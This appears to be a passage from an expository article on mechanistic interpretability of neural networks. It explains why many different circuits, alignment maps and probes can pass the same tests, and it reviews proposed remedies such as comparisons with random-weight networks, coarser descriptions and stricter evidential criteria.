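Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate the circuits of a realistic model, but they tested a somewhat larger one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuits or at least 3,209.

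### Causal abstraction and unrestricted maps

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to neurons using a test from the theory of causal abstraction. According to this theory, a network implements an algorithm if a researcher can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on either have matching effects.

In the names task, for example, one possible algorithm records whether the giver is the person named first or second, then answers with the other name. If Mary is named first and John second, and John is the giver, the algorithm records "second" and answers "Mary". If a researcher changes the record to "first", the algorithm answers "John". To test whether a language model implements this algorithm, the researcher has to find the same record in the model and change it there.

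The record may be spread over many neurons, so she uses an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activation vector $h$ as a new list of numbers. She lets some of these numbers, $v$, stand for the record, and leaves the others, $r$, alone. She then takes the value $v'$ from a text in which the giver is named first, puts it in place of $v$, and translates the result back into activations:

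$$\phi(h) = (v, r), \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}(v', r)$$

If the model now outputs "John", its output matches the algorithm's on this pair of texts. The score is the share of pairs on which the outputs match. In practice, a program adjusts $\phi$ to maximize the score.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test excludes almost nothing if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm that solves it, provided that four other assumptions hold:

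- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some state of the layer produces that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though the second and third can fail.

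The proof works because a complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer preserves the whole text, $\phi$ can calculate who the giver is even if the model never does. When the researcher changes the record, $\phi^{-1}$ can return a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires, since the layer has such a state for every answer. A powerful probe can mislead her in the same way.

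Sutter and colleagues also showed that a program can find such maps in practice. They tested the names task on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. With a small neural network as the map, they got perfect scores from untrained models with random weights. The largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the map's score was nearly perfect from the start.

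The choice of map also changed the apparent location of a computation. In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. When the researchers used linear maps, which can only mix activations in fixed proportions, the comparisons within each pair were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two. With more flexible maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the comparisons happen early in the network, which the results from the flexible maps would not have suggested.

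Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that researchers should use only linear maps, as most already do. The theorem does not apply to these, and on the names task the linear scores rose roughly as the model's own ability did, as one would hope. But this reply requires assuming that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results here but admit that they cannot formally justify doing so. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have contributed to the scores.

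Limiting the maps does not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches by assigning steps directly to groups of neurons, without a learned map.

Testing the map on new inputs may be a better defense. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from a limited number of examples or that the map they learn will work on other inputs. A perfect score therefore means little unless the researcher limits the map's flexibility or tests it on inputs that are really different from those used to find it.

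### Different circuits in pretrained language models

Language models might have fewer explanations than small networks trained on logic puzzles. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from a list of unrelated words. After reading "A B C D", some other words, and then "A B C" again, a model should predict "D". The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

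The researchers divided words into four groups by how often they appeared in the models' training data, and added a fifth, mixed group. They then used an automatic method that removes the connections in a model that have little effect on its output. They ran it three times for each group in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words had real differences, but these were tiny compared with the variation from one extraction to the next. In the largest model, two circuits for different groups shared on average 36.6 percent of their combined connections, while two circuits for the same group, extracted from different samples of words, shared 38.5 percent. Someone who extracted only one circuit for each group would not see this variation, and might well conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

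Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections that appeared in all five groups' circuits and added those found for only one group. The added connections improved performance on the other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own, depending on the model, which suggests they were not specialized for rare words. In every model but the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five groups recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

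A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. The researchers' method detected the difference in these models, both in the circuits' connections and in what the circuits could do. This makes the negative result for rare and common words much more convincing. They also found a similar pattern in a second task, in which the model had to choose between "is" and "are".

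The experiment does not rule out finer differences. The method treats a connection as present or absent for the whole text, so it could miss a mechanism that differs only at certain words, or two features that pass through the same attention head. It could also miss advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a lenient test can make a circuit look more complete than it is. When they kept only the connections common to all five groups, accuracy ranged from 12 to 62 percent across the models. When they also kept every other outgoing connection from the same components, as many researchers do, it ranged from 51 to 99 percent. In the second case, much of the computation runs through connections that the researcher did not include in the circuit.

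Yavuz found alternatives within much smaller groups of neurons. In his second study, three models with about one to two billion weights answered two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, a model has to identify France and then its capital, Paris. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 selected neurons while the model answered only the first step, then copied them into a run on the full question. The model then usually preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

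Yavuz then tested every subset of the 12 neurons. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Among the questions on which the whole group changed the answer, there were two such subsets for 3 out of 10 in one model, 7 out of 10 in another and 7 out of 8 in the third. A researcher who had found only one of these subsets could have reported it as the place where the model keeps the intermediate answer, and could have supported that claim with a large effect and a good random control.

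Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original answer led the other by a small margin, but for 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Perhaps a small margin is easier to overturn. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger margins after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. He also identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two answers, without checking what the model would write.

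These subsets also may not be where the model normally works out the intermediate answer, since changing some neurons can alter the output even if the model does the relevant work elsewhere, as with the edits to stored facts. Copying activations from an unrelated question also lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the original answer. Yavuz's experiment is therefore good evidence that several interventions can have the same effect, but weaker evidence that the model has several copies of the same mechanism.

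### Results from networks that have learned nothing

Too many explanations can pass even a demanding test. A very large record also makes it easy to find meaningless patterns. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis appeared to detect activity in the salmon's brain related to the people's emotions. It tested so many points in the brain that some seemed to respond by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

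Gall would have run the same risk if he had compared 100 patches of cortex with 27 faculties. Complete access increases the risk because there is much more to compare, but a network researcher can also check any apparent match on thousands of new texts.

Testing on new texts does not rule out patterns that are real but unrelated to what the network has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers trained probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then gave BERT random weights, trained new probes, and repeated this 100 times. Probes on the trained network were not reliably better than probes on the random ones at any layer. A random network still passes on much of the information in the words, and a probe can learn to use it, so the original probes' success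 does not show that BERT had learned to represent the reviewer's opinion at every layer.

The paper proposes this comparison as a general test. The researcher applies her whole method to $B$ networks with random weights, counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the real one, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

If $p$ is small, a random network would rarely give such a good result. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.01. A researcher can also use less drastic controls that test different things, such as a network with only one random layer or a checkpoint from partway through training. Randomizing one layer, for instance, helps test whether that layer's training matters.

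Comparing a trained network with random ones can change where a researcher thinks something happens. In the paper's part-of-speech test, only BERT's middle layers were reliably better than random networks, although probes could read parts of speech from the other layers too. Another test used a Pythia model's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The word vectors that enter the model already explained about 45 percent of the variation. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38 percent by the end, while the trained layers slightly increased it. A researcher who compared each layer only with guessing could have credited the first layers with geographic information that was mostly present in their input.

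These controls are worth running, but more than one explanation can pass them. In the network with two units, both copies of the input are real, so a comparison with random networks would give no reason to prefer either. The paper therefore treats the test as a minimum standard.

### Whether a useful explanation is enough

One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation. If a circuit lets an engineer predict and change a model's behavior, she may not care that another circuit would have worked just as well. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defended patching along a direction partly on these grounds, arguing that the results were useful for prediction and control even if the patches sometimes worked through a normally dormant pathway.

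This is reasonable for many purposes, but an explanation that works for one purpose can fail for another. An engineer who believes that only the first of the two copying units matters will predict the output correctly on every ordinary input. But if she removes that unit to stop the network from copying, she will fail, because the other unit is still there.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to judging a method by its success on a practical test in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Success is a good sign only if the test rules out explanations that would also pass it but fail in real use. They point to probes that stop working on new kinds of text, and to edits that fail when someone rewords the question. A researcher can find such failures by trial and error without any theory of identifiability. That may be good enough for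 low-stakes work, but for a safety measure she would want to know about the failures before they happen.

Someone who takes the practical view also has to give up the claim that certain neurons are the part of the network responsible for an answer. She can still say that changing those neurons changes the answer, which is useful to know.

### Uniqueness at a coarser level

Another response is that the mechanism is unique, but researchers have described it in too much detail. "The two units both pass on the input" is a single correct description, even though two different circuits pass the sufficiency test. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret their 75 circuits roughly as different samples of the connections that can carry out one copying mechanism. Most of the attention heads known to do this kind of copying were among the components shared by all the word groups.

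Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A researcher can then ask whether two models work in the same way without first describing how they work.

Sun and Toneva estimate this by making variants of each model, changing components that don't affect the behavior. They compare the activations of all these networks. If two models share an interpretation, a variant of the first model should be about as similar to the second model as it is to the first. The score is close to 1 if the comparison cannot distinguish the models and close to 0 if it always can.

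They tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers to carry out each one. Transformers with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the method also picked up broad similarities.

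Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the names task, for which other researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings but is not fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which components they could safely change.

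Sun and Toneva's results suggest that there can be good evidence that two models perform a task the same way, even without good evidence for which circuit performs it. But whether two models count as equivalent depends on how coarse a description the researcher chooses and which maps she allows between the network and the description. If she allows every map and asks only about inputs and outputs, all networks that solve the task become equivalent. Sun and Toneva accept this dependence and argue that a definition without it would not work.

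A coarser description can also leave out the location. A researcher can explain how a model solves a task by saying that it sorts the list before checking it, without identifying where the sorting happens. This explanation is enough to predict what kinds of list will confuse the model, but not to decide which attention heads to change.

### Stricter criteria

Joshi and colleagues would rather keep the claims about mechanisms and demand more evidence for them. They want researchers to specify the exact quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations that their evidence cannot distinguish. For example, an activation patch that changes the answer shows that changing those components is enough to alter the model's behavior. Researchers who say they have found "the circuit" are also claiming that the model needs those components and that no others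 would have the same effect, which the patch does not show.

To see how common this is, they examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the result depended on how much the coders thought words like "encodes" imply, which many readers may take less literally. Still, the difference between "a circuit" and "the circuit" is easy to overlook in a paper that reports only one.

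The benefit of stricter criteria depends on why several explanations passed the looser ones. If the explanations predict different results for some intervention, a researcher with complete access can perform that intervention and rule out at least one.

If thousands of explanations pass a test, a researcher can report what they have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In their largest model, only about a quarter of a circuit's connections appeared in all three extractions for the same group of words, so someone who ran the method once could not have known which connections to trust.

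Some explanations differ only in how they describe the same activations. For example, one may describe a neuron with values of 0, 1 and 2 as computing AND and another as computing OR, or they may use different maps to translate a layer's state into the steps of an algorithm. Another patch may not help choose between them, because a flexible enough map can fit its result. The researcher can reject maps that fail on unfamiliar names or that work equally well on random networks. She still has to decide how complicated a map to accept, and she should do so before she sees which layer that choice favors.
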